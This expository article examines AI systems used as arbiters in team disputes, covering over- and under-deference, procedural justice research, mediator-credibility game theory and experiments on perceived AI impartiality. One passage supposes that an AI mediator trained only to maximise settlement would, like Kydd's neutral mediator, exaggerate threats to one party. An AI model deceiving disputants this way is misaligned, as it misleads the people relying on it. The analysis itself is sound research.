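# AI systems as impartial arbiters in human teams, and the risk of misplaced deference

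## What is an AI arbiter in a team, and when is deference to it misplaced?

An AI arbiter is an AI system used to settle or steer disagreements among people. It may be a chatbot that runs a team's discussion, a program that helps two colleagues reach a compromise, a system whose ruling the people in a dispute have agreed to obey, or software that manages people and decides their disputes as part of that role. Recent arbiters mostly run on large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text that can process a dispute described in ordinary language and reply in the same way.

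Mediators, judges, meeting chairs and bosses have long helped settle disagreements. Giving this work to a machine is attractive partly because a machine seems to have no side, with no friends on the team and no promotion to chase. People tend to accept decisions from a third party they consider neutral, for reasons psychologists have studied since the 1970s, and this acceptance ends quarrels even when the decision is wrong. Deference means accepting a decision or suggestion because of who or what made it, without judging its merits. Whether it is misplaced depends on how often the arbiter is right and how often the team would have been right without the arbiter.

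### Four roles, from least power to most

Suppose a support team of six shares weekend duty, and someone has to work this Saturday. Ines says Karl agreed to work her shift that day. Karl says he agreed on the condition that she work his shift the following week, which she now refuses to do. The team has a written rule about swaps, and a chat log contains most of what the two told each other.

A facilitator runs a group's discussion by summarising, prompting and keeping order. An AI facilitator would open the Monday meeting, ask the quieter members what they remember and post a summary at the end, but the team would still make the decision. The role carries little power, though more than it seems to. Wang and Dow (2026), in *Designing AI-Supported Focus Groups*, point out that choices about when to step in, how to summarise and which thread to follow shape what people disclose and what a group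 treats as important. A summary headed "Karl's withdrawal from the swap", for example, favours one account by implying that Karl had agreed to the swap. Wang and Dow also grade the role by authority, from a backstage tool that helps a human moderator, through a visible co-host, to a host that sets the agenda alone. They expect a system's mistakes to do more damage the more authority it has, because participants may follow a host even when it has misread the group. Their framework is based on earlier research, and they call for controlled comparisons to test it.

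A mediator helps people reach their own agreement. The Singapore Convention on Mediation, a treaty on international settlements, describes the mediator as "lacking the authority to impose a solution" (quoted in a United Nations lecture). An AI mediator would write to Ines and Karl separately, find out that Karl mostly cares about one Sunday in June, and propose a trade that either of them may refuse. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) compared AI mediators with novice human ones and found that the AI mediators were better at reducing negative emotion.

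Mediators vary widely in how much influence they exert. In *What Could a Leader Learn from a Mediator?*, Bowles contrasts weak mediators, who keep the talk fair and constructive, with strong ones, who suggest solutions, draft agreements and press the parties towards a particular result. Software can fall anywhere in this range. *LLMediator* (Westermann, Savelka and Benyekhlef, 2023) describes an early prototype, built on the language model GPT-4, with three settings. It could offer a party a calmer wording of an angry message, draft an intervention for a human mediator to edit, or intervene in the dispute on its own. The researchers thought the third setting needed considerable study before it was deployed.

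An arbitrator's decision binds the people in dispute. Ines and Karl would each submit an account along with the chat log, and the system would return a ruling that Karl works Saturday. In formal arbitration, the law backs the ruling, though it has its own difficulties with AI. In a team, the ruling is usually binding because of a company policy or a prior promise to abide by the result. A binding ruling can also provoke resistance. Bowles reports that people judge a process fairer the more control they feel they had over the outcome, and that people who think a process unfair are more likely to resist the outcome, openly or otherwise.

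A manager can do all of this and also holds power over the parties after the dispute is over. An AI manager would issue the same ruling on Saturday's shift, then assign next month's shifts and score both colleagues for reliability. *Managers Handling Disputes* (Karambayya and Brett, 1988) distinguishes managers from other third parties because their authority lets them reward and punish people beyond the dispute itself. Bowles argues that a leader with authority to decide cannot offer pure mediation, since everyone knows the leader can impose a decision if the talks fail, and cites evidence that mediators with this power press the parties harder. An AI manager that invites Ines and Karl to "find their own solution" is in the same position. Bowles adds that human leaders usually have a stake in the result. An AI manager has no career to protect, but the employer who configures it wants Saturday's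 shift staffed.

### Impartial, believed impartial, and right

Impartiality here means giving no party an advantage for reasons unrelated to the merits of its case. Philosophers use the word more broadly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) describes an impartial choice as one that a certain sort of consideration does not influence. It cites Bernard Gert's definition, on which a person is impartial only in some respect and with regard to some group. A claim that an arbiter is impartial therefore needs to specify both. For example, an AI arbiter might ignore whether a party is a man or a woman but still favour whoever submits the longer statement.

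An arbiter can also be impartial without knowing anything about the dispute. Ines and Karl could toss a coin, but a toss ignores the evidence in the chat log and will be right only about half the time in two-sided disputes. In *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation*, an essay on democratic authority, Estlund grants that "nothing could be fairer" than a coin toss between two people who want different things, and takes this as a reason to think fairness is not enough. When some answers are better than others, people have little reason to obey a procedure that ignores the difference.

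A more accurate arbiter can also be less impartial. Suppose senior and junior colleagues have 100 disputes, and each side is right in 50. One arbiter decides 80 correctly, with ten mistakes against each side. Another favours the senior colleague whenever the evidence is close. It decides 85 correctly, but all 15 of its mistakes are against juniors. A team that compared only the totals would choose the second arbiter despite its bias.

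Perceived impartiality is a third quantity, and the easiest to measure. It is how impartial people believe a decider to be. In *Exploring AI-Supported Disciplinary Mediation in Student Project Teams' Text-Based Communication*, Cheng, Chung and colleagues (2026) put a chatbot called Spritz into the text channels of four three-person student teams. Each team had 15 minutes to divide ten points among bug fixes, a business pitch and user research, and the script gave each member a different preferred split. A language model scored recent messages for tension. When the score reached 0.7 out of 1, the system paused the discussion, questioned each member in private and posted an anonymous summary of the answers.

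The students described Spritz as neutral, comparing it to a secretary or a moderator. They were more doubtful about a later version that would advise or challenge the team, and one said deadlocked colleagues could dismiss its judgement as "not understanding the situation". These findings are only suggestive, because the study involved 12 students and a scripted quarrel. They also reflect only what the students believed. The researchers did not analyse the conversations, so nobody knows whether the digests were even-handed. Westermann and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to "remain neutral", but a designer's instruction does not show that a system is neutral.

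### Counting misplaced deference

Over-deference is accepting an AI arbiter's wrong verdict, and under-deference is rejecting a correct one. Researchers who study AI advice call these errors over-reliance and under-reliance, as described in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments (Raees and Papangelis, 2026).

Suppose an AI arbiter rules on 100 disputes, each with two sides and one right answer, and gets 80 right. The team reviews every ruling, accepts 77 of the 80 right ones and 18 of the 20 wrong ones, and reverses the rest.

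| | Verdict right (80) | Verdict wrong (20) |
|---|---|---|
| Team accepts | 77 | 18 (over-deference) |
| Team reverses | 3 (under-deference) | 2 |

The over-deference rate is 18/20, or 90%, and the under-deference rate is 3/80, or just under 4%. Each dispute has only two sides, so reversing a wrong verdict produces the right one. The team therefore ends up right in 77 + 2 = 79 cases, compared with 80 if it had accepted every verdict without review.

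The team accepted 90% of the arbiter's wrong verdicts, but its accuracy fell below 80% because it reversed 4% of the right ones. A good arbiter gives few wrong verdicts, so reversing even a small share of its many right ones can outweigh the corrections. If *a* is the arbiter's accuracy, *u* the rate of under-deference and *o* the rate of over-deference, the team's final accuracy is *a*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *o*). Review helps only if (1 − *o*)(1 − *a*) is larger than *ua*, which means that more than half of the reversals have to be right. Only two of this team's five reversals were right. That is better than chance, since five random reversals would have corrected one wrong verdict on average, but too few for review to help.

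The overall acceptance rate does not show whether a team accepted the right verdicts. The team accepted 95 verdicts out of 100. Another team might also accept 95, but reverse five wrong ones and finish with 85 correct decisions. Raees and Papangelis make the same criticism of experiments that report only how often people agree with an AI system or switch to its answer.

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports a laboratory result close to the worked example, though it tested individuals with an optional AI assistant rather than a team with an arbiter. Participants attempted seven puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. Hidden instructions made the assistant give the correct answer on some puzzles and a confident wrong one on others. Participants who consulted it followed 92.7% of the right answers and 79.8% of the wrong ones. People without the assistant solved 45.8%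 of the puzzles, while those who had it solved 71.0% when it was accurate and 31.5% when it was faulty.

Teams can also rely too little on AI. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering questions with two AI helpers missed 3.9% of their chances to gain from correct advice, and wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out correct. The 1.7% can't be compared with the 90% above, because it is a share of the cases where the humans were right at first, while the 90% is a share of the cases where the arbiter was wrong. Published rates of "over-reliance" are comparable only if they use the same denominator.

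Rates also don't show how much harm each error does. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) treats over-reliance as the more serious error for community health workers, because a worker who rejects good advice falls back on her training and supervisors, while one who acts on bad advice may give the wrong dose. Disputes between colleagues rarely have such a safe fallback. If a team wrongly overturns the arbiter's ruling on who works Saturday, someone has to work that shift unfairly, just as they would if the team had accepted a wrong ruling.

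### When accepting a verdict is reasonable

The arithmetic suggests that a team can do well by deferring, and philosophers have a general argument for doing so, which Lange (2025) calls the track-record argument in *Epistemic Deference to AI*. If a source reliably outperforms you, your best route to the truth is to adopt its verdicts, because mixing in your own weaker reasons lowers your accuracy. Suppose the support team alone would settle 60 disputes in 100 correctly, compared with the arbiter's 80, and that their mistakes are independent. They will disagree in 44 cases, and the arbiter will be right in 32 of those and the team in 12. So even when the team has thought about a case and reached the opposite view, the odds favour the arbiter by nearly three to one.

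Shaw and Nave, who coined the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting AI answers with minimal scrutiny, accept that deferring to a statistically superior system may be optimal. Their own figures support this. Participants with the assistant averaged about 51%, slightly better than those without it, even though it was wrong on about half the trials. However, the puzzles are designed to fool people, so the comparison favors the assistant.

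*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) defines over-reliance as trusting an AI system when it performs worse than the person would have alone. By this standard, some of the 18 wrong verdicts left the team no worse off, because it would have got those disputes wrong without the AI too.

Lange nonetheless rejects total deference. An opaque system with a good record can come to look infallible, and users may assume it has already weighed whatever they know. Lange would have people defer by default except in four situations: the question is outside the domain where the system has proved itself, there is evidence of bias or recurring error, a comparably reliable source disagrees, or the user knows something relevant that the system plausibly did not consider. The last is the most likely to arise in a team. If a colleague heard Karl state his condition in the corridor,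 the chat log is incomplete, and the arbiter's general record is little evidence that it is right in this case.

Even with Lange's conditions, somebody has to judge whether one of them holds, and the team in the worked example was wrong in three of its five attempts. A team also rarely knows that its arbiter is right 80 times in 100, because nobody records how many disputes were settled correctly. Some disputes have no agreed right answer. Whether parents should get first choice of weekends, for example, is partly a question of values. Estlund argues that citizens may reasonably refuse to surrender their moral judgement to experts, however wise. A team member could likewise refuse to surrender theirs to a machine but, since obeying a ruling does not require believing it, still work the Saturday it assigns.

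### Detection and objection

People don't always act on what they believe, so scrutiny has two parts. Detection is noticing that a decision is wrong, and objection is contesting it. The definition of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis adopt also includes both, since it requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect "and to act upon that discrimination". The 18 wrong verdicts that stood could have stood because either part failed. Perhaps nobody saw the mistakes, or perhaps in ten of the cases two members saw the mistake and kept quiet, because the colleague who had won was sitting across the table or because the system that made the ruling also writes their ratings. Showing the team the evidence behind each verdict might help members detect mistakes but would do little to help them object.

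An arbiter's role affects how freely people can object to its mistakes. Anyone can contradict a facilitator's summary with little risk, but contradicting a manager may be risky even if the mistake is just as plain. Wang and Dow warn that even a visible AI co-host may lead people to hold back disagreement to avoid standing out. People may also object without having found a mistake, as when the loser of a dispute contests a sound ruling.

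Some studies therefore help show whether people notice an arbiter's errors, and others whether they object to them. Shaw and Nave's participants typed their answers alone, with nobody to offend, so when they followed a faulty answer, the most likely explanation is that they had not noticed the fault. Studies that ask people whether a decision was fair, or whether they would appeal against it, help show whether people would object, but reveal little about whether anyone could have spotted an error. An experiment that plants a mistake in front of a group and counts the corrections combines both failures in one number. To separate them, the researchers must also ask each member privately what he or she thought of the verdict.

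## Why do people accept decisions from a third party they believe to be neutral?

Psychologists have found that many people who lose a dispute accept the ruling partly because they judge a decision by how it was made. They call the perceived fairness of the process, as distinct from the outcome, procedural justice. According to the historical review *Procedural Justice*, earlier research focused on whether people thought they had received a fair share. Research on procedural justice began with legal disputes in the 1970s and soon spread to the workplace.

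### A hearing, even a useless one

The psychologist John Thibaut and the lawyer Laurens Walker laid the foundations in a 1975 book, also called *Procedural Justice*. They distinguished process control (control over the evidence and arguments that reach the decider) from decision control (control over the ruling). An AI arbitrator takes decision control away from Ines and Karl. They keep process control if they can choose which messages to submit, but lose it if the arbitrator searches the chat log by itself.

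Thibaut and Walker compared two kinds of simulated trial in their experiments. In one, each side's own advocate presented the evidence. In the other, an investigator working for the court collected it. Participants rated the trial with advocates as fairer, even when they lost.

People can value a hearing even when it cannot change the result. Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) let some students comment on a work target before the experimenter set it, others only afterwards, and others not at all. Students who commented beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who commented too late to change anything still rated it fairer than those who never commented. Thibaut and Walker's explanation, that people want to present their case because they expect it to help them win, does not fully explain this result. It also makes perceived fairness an unreliable way to judge an AI arbiter, since a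 developer can easily add a box where team members type their side of the story, and they can't tell whether it affected the ruling.

### Leventhal's six rules

The social psychologist Gerald Leventhal extended the question from trials to any procedure for allocating something. In *What Should Be Done with Equity Theory?* (1980), he proposed six rules people use to judge whether a procedure is fair, and expected people to weigh them differently depending on the situation. The examples below of procedures breaking these rules are invented.

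| Rule | What it requires | A breach in the Saturday dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The same treatment for everyone, over time | Ines gets two chances to reply and Karl gets one |
| Bias suppression | No self-interest or fixed preconceptions in the decider | The employer has set the arbiter to prefer whichever ruling saves overtime |
| Accuracy | Good information, properly used | The arbiter reads only half the chat log |
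| Correctability | A way to change or reverse a bad decision | Nobody can reopen the ruling |
| Representativeness | Attention to the concerns of everyone affected | Only the weekday staff had a say in the rule on swaps |
| Ethicality | Respect for basic moral standards | The arbiter searches private messages for evidence |

Bias suppression is the rule closest to impartiality. Correctability, the rule that mistaken decisions can be appealed and changed, helps only if somebody notices a mistake and objects. If a team decides not to appeal because it sees no obvious bias, it is treating bias suppression as a substitute for correctability.

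The rules also differ in how easily a party can check whether the arbiter followed them. Karl knows whether the arbiter asked for his account, but he can't tell from a single case whether it would have ruled the same way with the names reversed.

### Why losers go along

Tom Tyler and Allan Lind thought people value a hearing partly because they learn from it about their place in a group. Their *A Relational Model of Authority in Groups* (1992) identifies three things people look for in an authority: neutrality, trustworthy motives, and treatment that recognises their standing as members. An employee whose manager listens politely and applies the rules evenly learns that the group takes him seriously, which matters to him whatever the manager decides.

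Neutrality also has a practical value in a lasting group, whose members face the same authority repeatedly. If they believe it is even-handed, they can expect their wins and losses to come out fairly over the years, so they don't need to fight over each decision.

Tyler's *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) drew on a survey of 1,575 Chicago residents, many of whom had recently dealt with the police or the courts. Their views of these authorities depended more on how fair the procedure had seemed than on whether they had got what they wanted. A survey can't rule out that people who already respected the police remembered fairer treatment, but the experiments on hearings support the same conclusion.

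People can accept a ruling they dislike. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An Integrative Framework*, report that people's satisfaction with an outcome depends more on whether the outcome is fair, while their opinion of the institution behind it depends more on whether the procedure is fair. A team member could resent having to work Saturday and still think well of the arbiter who decided it. Grootelaar and Van den Bos (2018), in *How litigants in Dutch courtrooms come to trust judges*, argue that the strength of the link between fair procedure and trust in judges depends on the context, including how much the outcome matters to the litigant.

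It is less clear that Karl can learn anything about his standing from a program's courtesy, because the program is not a member of the team. However, the employer who chose the program has power over everyone on the team.

### Fairness as a substitute for knowledge

Fairness heuristic theory, which Lind developed with Kees van den Bos and others, explains how people get from a fair procedure to an accepted decision. Choi and Chao (2024), in *For Me or Against Me?*, set out the dilemma from which it starts. The reasoning then runs in four steps:

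1. Giving time and effort to an organisation can secure a person's place in it, but also exposes that person to exploitation.
2. The person would therefore like to know whether those in charge can be trusted, and usually has little direct evidence.
3. How they behave is easier to see. The person forms a quick overall impression of their fairness from whatever information is available and easy to interpret, such as whether they asked for both sides of a story.
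4. That impression then guides later choices, including whether to accept a decision or go on cooperating, without a fresh inquiry each time.

In *When Do We Need Procedural Fairness?*, Van den Bos, Wilke and Lind (1998) tested whether people rely on fair procedures when they don't know if an authority can be trusted. They told some participants that the authority was trustworthy, told others that it was not, and told the rest nothing. Being able to give an opinion made people react better to the outcome mainly when they had been told nothing. Related experiments found that information about fairness had more influence when it came first, so an arbiter's opening questions may matter more than its later conduct.

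None of the four steps requires anyone to examine the decision itself. A courteous, balanced manner is weak evidence that an authority doesn't mean to exploit people, and no evidence that it read the chat log correctly. Someone who concludes that an arbiter is probably right because it treats people fairly may never look for mistakes. That people draw this conclusion is an inference from the theory, because these experiments measured how people felt about outcomes and did not plant errors for them to find.

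People can be expected to rely on this shortcut with a newly installed AI arbiter, because nobody on the team knows its record and it can write in the same measured tone whether its ruling is right or wrong. Choi and Chao found that people who received an unfavourable decision considered an AI decision-maker fairer than a human one.

Trust also changes how people react to bad decisions and procedures. In three studies by Bianchi, Brockner, Van den Bos and colleagues, people who trusted an authority reacted especially badly only when both the procedure and the outcome were poor, while people who distrusted it reacted especially well only when both were good. A trusted arbiter can therefore make a bad ruling or use a bad procedure without provoking an especially bad reaction, as long as it doesn't do both. However, in *The role of authority power in explaining procedural fairness effects*,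 van Dijke, De Cremer and Mayer (2010) argue that unfair procedures damage trust most when the authority has a lot of power over people. On this view, an AI manager that looked unfair would lose more trust than an AI facilitator with the same fault.

### Should anyone believe a mediator who only wants peace?

Political scientists who study war have been more critical of neutrality. Kydd (2003) argued in *Which Side Are You On?* that a neutral mediator is useless for the common task of persuading a party to make a concession by warning that the other side will otherwise fight.

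The model has three players. Player 1 holds most of something and is content to keep it. Player 2 might fight for a larger share, depending on the cost of fighting, which only he knows. The third player, a mediator, has some imperfect information about that cost. She speaks to player 1, who makes an offer, and player 2 accepts it or fights.

Suppose Karl is scheduled to work on Saturday and hints that he will make a formal complaint. If he is bluffing, Ines doesn't need to offer him anything. If he means it, she would rather give up a Sunday in June than go through a hearing. A mediator who wants only to avoid the complaint should tell her that Karl means it, whatever the mediator really thinks, because if she believes it she will offer more, which makes a complaint less likely. Ines can work this out too, so she learns nothing from the warning.

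Kydd's illustrative values show how strong the mediator's temptation to lie can be. Player 1 holds 60% of the disputed good and has a 40% chance of winning a fight. If the whole good is worth 1, the cost of a fight is 0.3 for player 1 and between 0 and 0.4 for player 2. The mediator's information is right 60% of the time. If it suggests that player 2 is bluffing, and the mediator reports this and player 1 believes her, Kydd's formulas give an offer of 50% of the good and a 20% chance of a fight. If she lies, the offer rises to about 58% and the chance of a fight falls to about 3%.

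Now let *β* measure how much the mediator cares about player 1's share. It is 0 if she is neutral and 1 if she cares as much as player 1 does. If a fight also lowers the mediator's payoff by 0.3, her expected payoff is 0.480*β* − 0.06 from telling the truth and 0.416*β* − 0.01 from lying. A neutral mediator therefore does better by lying, and telling the truth is better only when *β* is above about 0.78, which means she must be firmly on player 1's side. But if *β* is above about 1.38, she is too partisan, and when her information suggests that player 2 really will fight, she would hide the danger to stop player 1 from giving anything away.

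Kydd illustrates the argument with two wars. In 1982 the American Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, had an envoy tell Argentina's ruler that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. The warning was true, but Haig sympathised with Britain and the Argentines did not believe it. In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade for talks as other Russians warned that NATO might invade, and Serbia, which regarded Russia as a friend, accepted NATO's terms. Neither mediator was neutral, so the cases are evidence that people trust a friend over an opponent's friend, but little evidence about whether they trust a mediator who takes no side.

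### The replies

Much of the later argument depends on what "unbiased" means. Kydd's unbiased mediator doesn't care about the terms of a deal. Rauchhaus (2006), in *Asymmetric Information, Mediation, and Conflict Management*, instead calls a mediator impartial if her preferred settlement lies between the two under consideration. Because she cares about the terms, she has less reason to frighten one side into giving too much. Rauchhaus's model and his analysis of international disputes both indicate that impartial mediators generally do better than biased ones.

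Kydd (2005), in *The Honest Broker*, accepted that the two results need not conflict and defended unbiased mediators for a different task. In that task, each party fears that the other will take a concession and give nothing back, and the mediator assures each that the other can be trusted. She is believable if she would rather see no deal than see either side cheated. Bias destroys her credibility in a single encounter, but if she expects to deal with the parties again, concern for her reputation can keep her honest even when she is mildly biased.

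Other researchers looked for ways to make a neutral mediator believable or questioned whether bias helps. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues, in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*, accept that bias can add credibility but argue that the risk of being caught lying can too, and that mediators from democracies face more of this risk because the press is more likely to expose them. Beber (2012), in *International Mediation, Selection Effects, and the Question of Bias*, argues that biased third parties make relatively ineffective mediators, and that third parties likely to resolve a dispute are unlikely to mediate it.

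Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, argue that anyone who would bluff to an opponent will also bluff to any mediator who learns about the parties only by talking to them. When the parties are free to refuse a settlement, a mediator can improve on what they would achieve alone only if she has information they can't get themselves. Their reanalysis of data on 688 international disputes supports this, since passing information between the parties had no significant effect on ending a dispute when the mediator lacked an outside source.

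An AI mediator that knows only what Ines and Karl type is in that position when it tells Ines that Karl is serious. The chat log gives it no information that Ines lacks, since both of them can read it. The mediator may still calm them down or spot a trade they missed, but the model includes neither possibility.

Despite their differences, Kydd and Rauchhaus agree that a mediator who cares only about avoiding conflict won't be credible. But settlement is a natural thing to measure in an AI mediator. In *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?*, for instance, Hale, Kim and colleagues asked raters whether each intervention made a resolution more likely. A developer who trained a system on that score alone would build something close to Kydd's neutral mediator. In Kydd's account, the parties know what the mediator wants, but Ines probably doesn't know what the vendor rewarded, and may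 believe a warning that she ought to discount.

### How disputants treat a mediator with a side

Experiments with human mediators show that people respond to partisanship, though not always as Kydd's model would suggest. *General Alignment and Overt Support in Biased Mediation* (Wittmer, Carnevale and Walker, 1991) distinguishes a mediator's interests, which may coincide with one side's, from her recommendations, which may favour one side regardless of her interests.

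Arad and Carnevale (1994), in *Partisanship Effects in Judgments of Fairness and Trust in Third Parties*, asked pro-Israeli and neutral participants to judge proposals for resolving the conflict in Jerusalem. Some proposals were even-handed and others favoured Israel, and the researchers described the third party as pro-Israeli, pro-Palestinian, neutral or of unknown views. Neutral participants trusted the neutral third party, while pro-Israeli participants trusted the pro-Israeli one regardless of how fair the proposal was. Pro-Israeli participants also trusted a pro-Israeli third party more than a pro-Palestinian one when both made the same even-handed proposal. This fits Kydd's claim that people will take unwelcome advice from a friend. However, the study included partisans of only one side, and they judged proposals rather than negotiating.

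In *The Effects of Partisan 3rd Parties on Negotiator Behavior and Outcome Perceptions* (Conlon and Ross, 1993), the third party imposed a settlement and was therefore an arbitrator in the sense used here. Before negotiating, participants learned that this person had ties either to their own side or to their opponent's. Those facing an opponent's ally expected less, and were afterwards more satisfied with both the outcome and the third party than those who had expected help. A reputation for neutrality may therefore reduce satisfaction if it leads both sides to expect to win.

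Disputants can also see bias in a mediator's attempt to be helpful. *Disputing Neutrality* describes a mediation session between two friends, Sheila and Doreen, who disagreed about a loan. The mediator showed concern for Sheila, then told her she was welcome to play a taped telephone call as evidence. Doreen objected to the tape and accused the mediator of bias.

Arad and Carnevale warn that behaviour that looks even-handed to outsiders is likely to look biased to disputants. If the same holds for software, Ines and Karl, who have a stake in Saturday's shift, may each think an AI arbiter's summary is slanted, while their four colleagues with no stake find it fair. A survey of only people with no stake would not detect the disputants' perception of bias.

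### How small groups grant authority

A group can also defer to someone just because of a title. Status characteristics theory, which the sociologists Joseph Berger, Bernard Cohen and Morris Zelditch set out in 1972, explains how this happens when people work together on a task and want to get it right. Members notice a difference between them, such as rank, occupation or a known skill. Unless something shows that the difference is irrelevant, they treat it as a sign of who will do the task well. They then let the person they expect more from speak more, receive that person's contributions more favorably, and are more likely to give way when they disagree. Much of this happens without a deliberate decision.

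In the standard experiment, two people in separate rooms judge whether black or white covers more of a pattern. The areas are nearly equal, so there is no obvious answer. Each person makes a first choice, sees what is supposedly the partner's choice, and then makes a final one. The researchers control the choices shown so that the partners often seem to disagree. James Moore (1968) told some junior-college students that their partner was from Stanford University and others that their partner was from a high school. Students changed their answers more often when they were told the partner was from Stanford, although attending Stanford has no evident bearing on judging patterns.

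Berger and colleagues later expressed the result as a formula. The probability that a person keeps their first answer is *m* + *q*(*e*ₛ − *e*ₒ), where *e*ₛ and *e*ₒ are the levels of performance expected of oneself and the other person, *m* is the probability when those levels are equal, and *q* is how strongly the gap between them affects behaviour. If *m* is 0.65 and *q* is 0.1, someone who rates a partner one unit higher will keep their first answer 55% of the time instead of 65%. The formula has no term for whether the partner is right. A title that raised expectations without improving the arbiter would therefore make a team accept more of its verdicts, whether correct or wrong.

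In a 1954 study, E. Paul Torrance had bomber crews work together on problems unrelated to flying. He found that crews were more likely to adopt a correct answer when it came from the pilot than when it came from the gunner.

Berger and his colleagues developed the theory for people, and experiments have yet to establish whether it applies to software. If an AI system called "arbitrator" or "team lead" does acquire status in this way, a team might reduce that status by keeping a visible record of the system's mistakes. Under the theory, members combine new evidence of ability with what they already assume, so the record should weaken the effect of the title but not remove it.

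## Do people see AI systems as more impartial, and do they object less to their decisions?

When asked to compare the two, people usually rate an AI system as less biased than a human decision-maker, though many would still rather have a human decide about them. It is less clear whether they object less when an AI decides against them, partly because few experiments let participants object. Most of the evidence comes from short written scenarios about hiring, pay and discipline, in which people imagine an unnamed "AI system" or "algorithm". Only a few involve a dispute between colleagues.

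### Less biased, and less wanted

In *Artificial Intelligence Can't Be Charmed*, Claudy, Aquino and Graso (2022) asked 118 people to imagine applying for jobs at two companies, one where an experienced human resources manager would decide by personal judgement and one where an AI program would decide using large amounts of data. Participants rated which would be more impartial on a slider from −10 (the human) to +10 (the AI). The average rating was 4.18, which is 0.81 standard deviations from the midpoint (Cohen's *d*). Anything above 0.8 is conventionally considered a large effect.

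Yet 76.7% of the same people wanted the human manager to decide about them. They also thought the manager gave them a better chance of getting the job. One explained that "the machine doesn't take into account my charm". Of the minority who chose the AI, 93% gave its lack of bias as a reason. Many applicants apparently saw impartiality as a drawback because they wanted a decision-maker they could influence.

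People can see an algorithm as more objective than a person even when both show the same bias. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues (2022) described a technology company that hired almost no women because the first round of screening rated them lower than men. Some participants read that an HR specialist did the screening, and others that a self-learning algorithm did. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the algorithm's objectivity at 51 and the specialist's at 25 (*d* = 1.04). The wording of the questions probably explains part of this gap, because two of the three asked whether the screener was "data-driven" and relied on facts, which is close to a description of an algorithm.

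Surveys show similar optimism about AI. Choi and Chao cite a 2022 Pew Research Center survey. Among respondents who saw racial and ethnic bias as a problem in hiring and performance reviews, 54% thought AI would make these practices fairer and 13% thought it would make the problem worse. *Assumptions About Algorithms' Capacity for Discrimination* (Jago and Laurin, 2022) used seven studies to test whether people assume algorithms discriminate less than humans do.

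People can see AI as less biased than a manager without seeing it as especially fair. Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 488 Germans in June 2025 for *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*. Respondents gave AI recommendations an average of 2.92 out of 5 for being trustworthy, fair and unbiased, just below the midpoint. The German legal system scored 3.20 on similar questions. A court is a more demanding comparison than an HR manager because it has rules of evidence and its decisions can be appealed.

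The respondents then read a story in which a landlord and a tenant go to court and a generative AI tool mediates without a human judge. The benefit they mentioned most often was saving time, followed by saving money. They mentioned more neutral decisions less often. Their most common worry was that the AI would make mistakes, followed by the lack of a human element. Respondents who thought AI fair were more likely to say that the benefits of AI mediation outweigh its risks, but respondents' opinions of the courts made no detectable difference to their answers. So support for an AI mediator did not seem to come from disappointment with human judges.

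### When people choose the machine

Preferences shift when people have a reason to suspect the human of bias. In their second study, Claudy and colleagues had 369 participants choose between a human and an AI program as the decision-maker in four situations: a job application, a round of layoffs, a university application and a loan. The human favored people with certain characteristics, such as a particular race, gender or age. Participants were told that they had these characteristics, that they lacked them, or that they might or might not have them.

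In the third study, 318 participants imagined being a retail manager whom others in the profession either respected or looked down on, then chose who would interview them for a new job.

| The human decider is likely to be | Chose the AI, second study | Chose the AI, third study |
|---|---|---|
| Biased in the participant's favour | 37% | 19.3% |
| Biased in an unknown direction | 63% | not tested |
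| Biased against the participant | 81% | 41.4% |

Participants in both studies found the AI more attractive when they expected the human to treat them unfavourably, but a majority chose it only in the second. This may be because participants in that study were told that the human had demographic preferences and that the program ignored demographic factors. A real team has no guarantee that its AI arbiter is neutral. In the third study, participants had to infer the human's bias from their own low standing, and most still preferred a human interviewer.

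The table also shows self-interest. When asked which procedure they would prefer if they wanted to secure the job, loan or place, 63% of participants in the second study picked the biased human when the bias helped them. The pro-Israeli participants who trusted a pro-Israeli third party whatever it proposed behaved much the same way. A support team might therefore disagree about whether to install an AI arbiter. Karl might want one because he thinks the team leader likes Ines, and Ines might oppose it for the same reason.

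Bigman, Yam and colleagues, in *Threat of racial and economic inequality increases preference for algorithm decision-making*, report a similar shift in medicine, where people are generally averse to algorithms making important decisions. However, all of these choices come before any decision, and a person who picked the AI could still contest its ruling.

### Losing to a machine

Choi and Chao studied how people react after a decision, in six experiments with 2,794 participants. In the first, which resembles the quarrel between Ines and Karl, 177 students at an Asian university each imagined being an intern arguing with another intern over who should get credit for a project and an offer to return to the company. The company passed the complaint either to an HR manager with ten years of experience or to an AI system trained on ten years of personnel data. Either one would review similar past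 incidents, the interns' previous behaviour and company policy. Each student then read that they had won or lost, and rated how fair, unbiased and impartial the decider was on a seven-point scale.

People who lost rated the AI 0.72 points fairer than the manager. People who won rated the manager 0.23 points fairer than the AI, a difference small enough to be chance. Losing lowered the manager's fairness score by 1.84 points and the AI's by only 0.89.

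The second experiment used a dispute over a bonus and recruited 421 adults in the United States, nearly all of them employed. Losing lowered the manager's fairness score by 2.35 points and the AI's by 1.51, so losers rated the AI 0.53 points higher than the manager. Participants who thought the decider fairer also found the decision more acceptable, and the published coefficients imply that the AI's advantage in fairness raised acceptability by about 0.4 points. This is an indirect effect, estimated through the fairness ratings. If people also disliked AI decisions for some unrelated reason, they might be no more accepting of them overall than of a human's.

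In the next two experiments, the decider judged an employee who had caused a car accident by speeding on the way to cover a colleague's shift. Choi and Chao ran the first with 248 Americans and the second with 638 people from other countries, mostly in Europe and Africa. The company imposed no penalty, suspended the driver for three months or fired the driver. Participants saw the AI's decision as fairer than a human's, and accepted it more readily, only when the driver was fired. This suggests that people would give an AI arbiter the most benefit of the doubt on its harshest rulings, where a mistake does the most harm.

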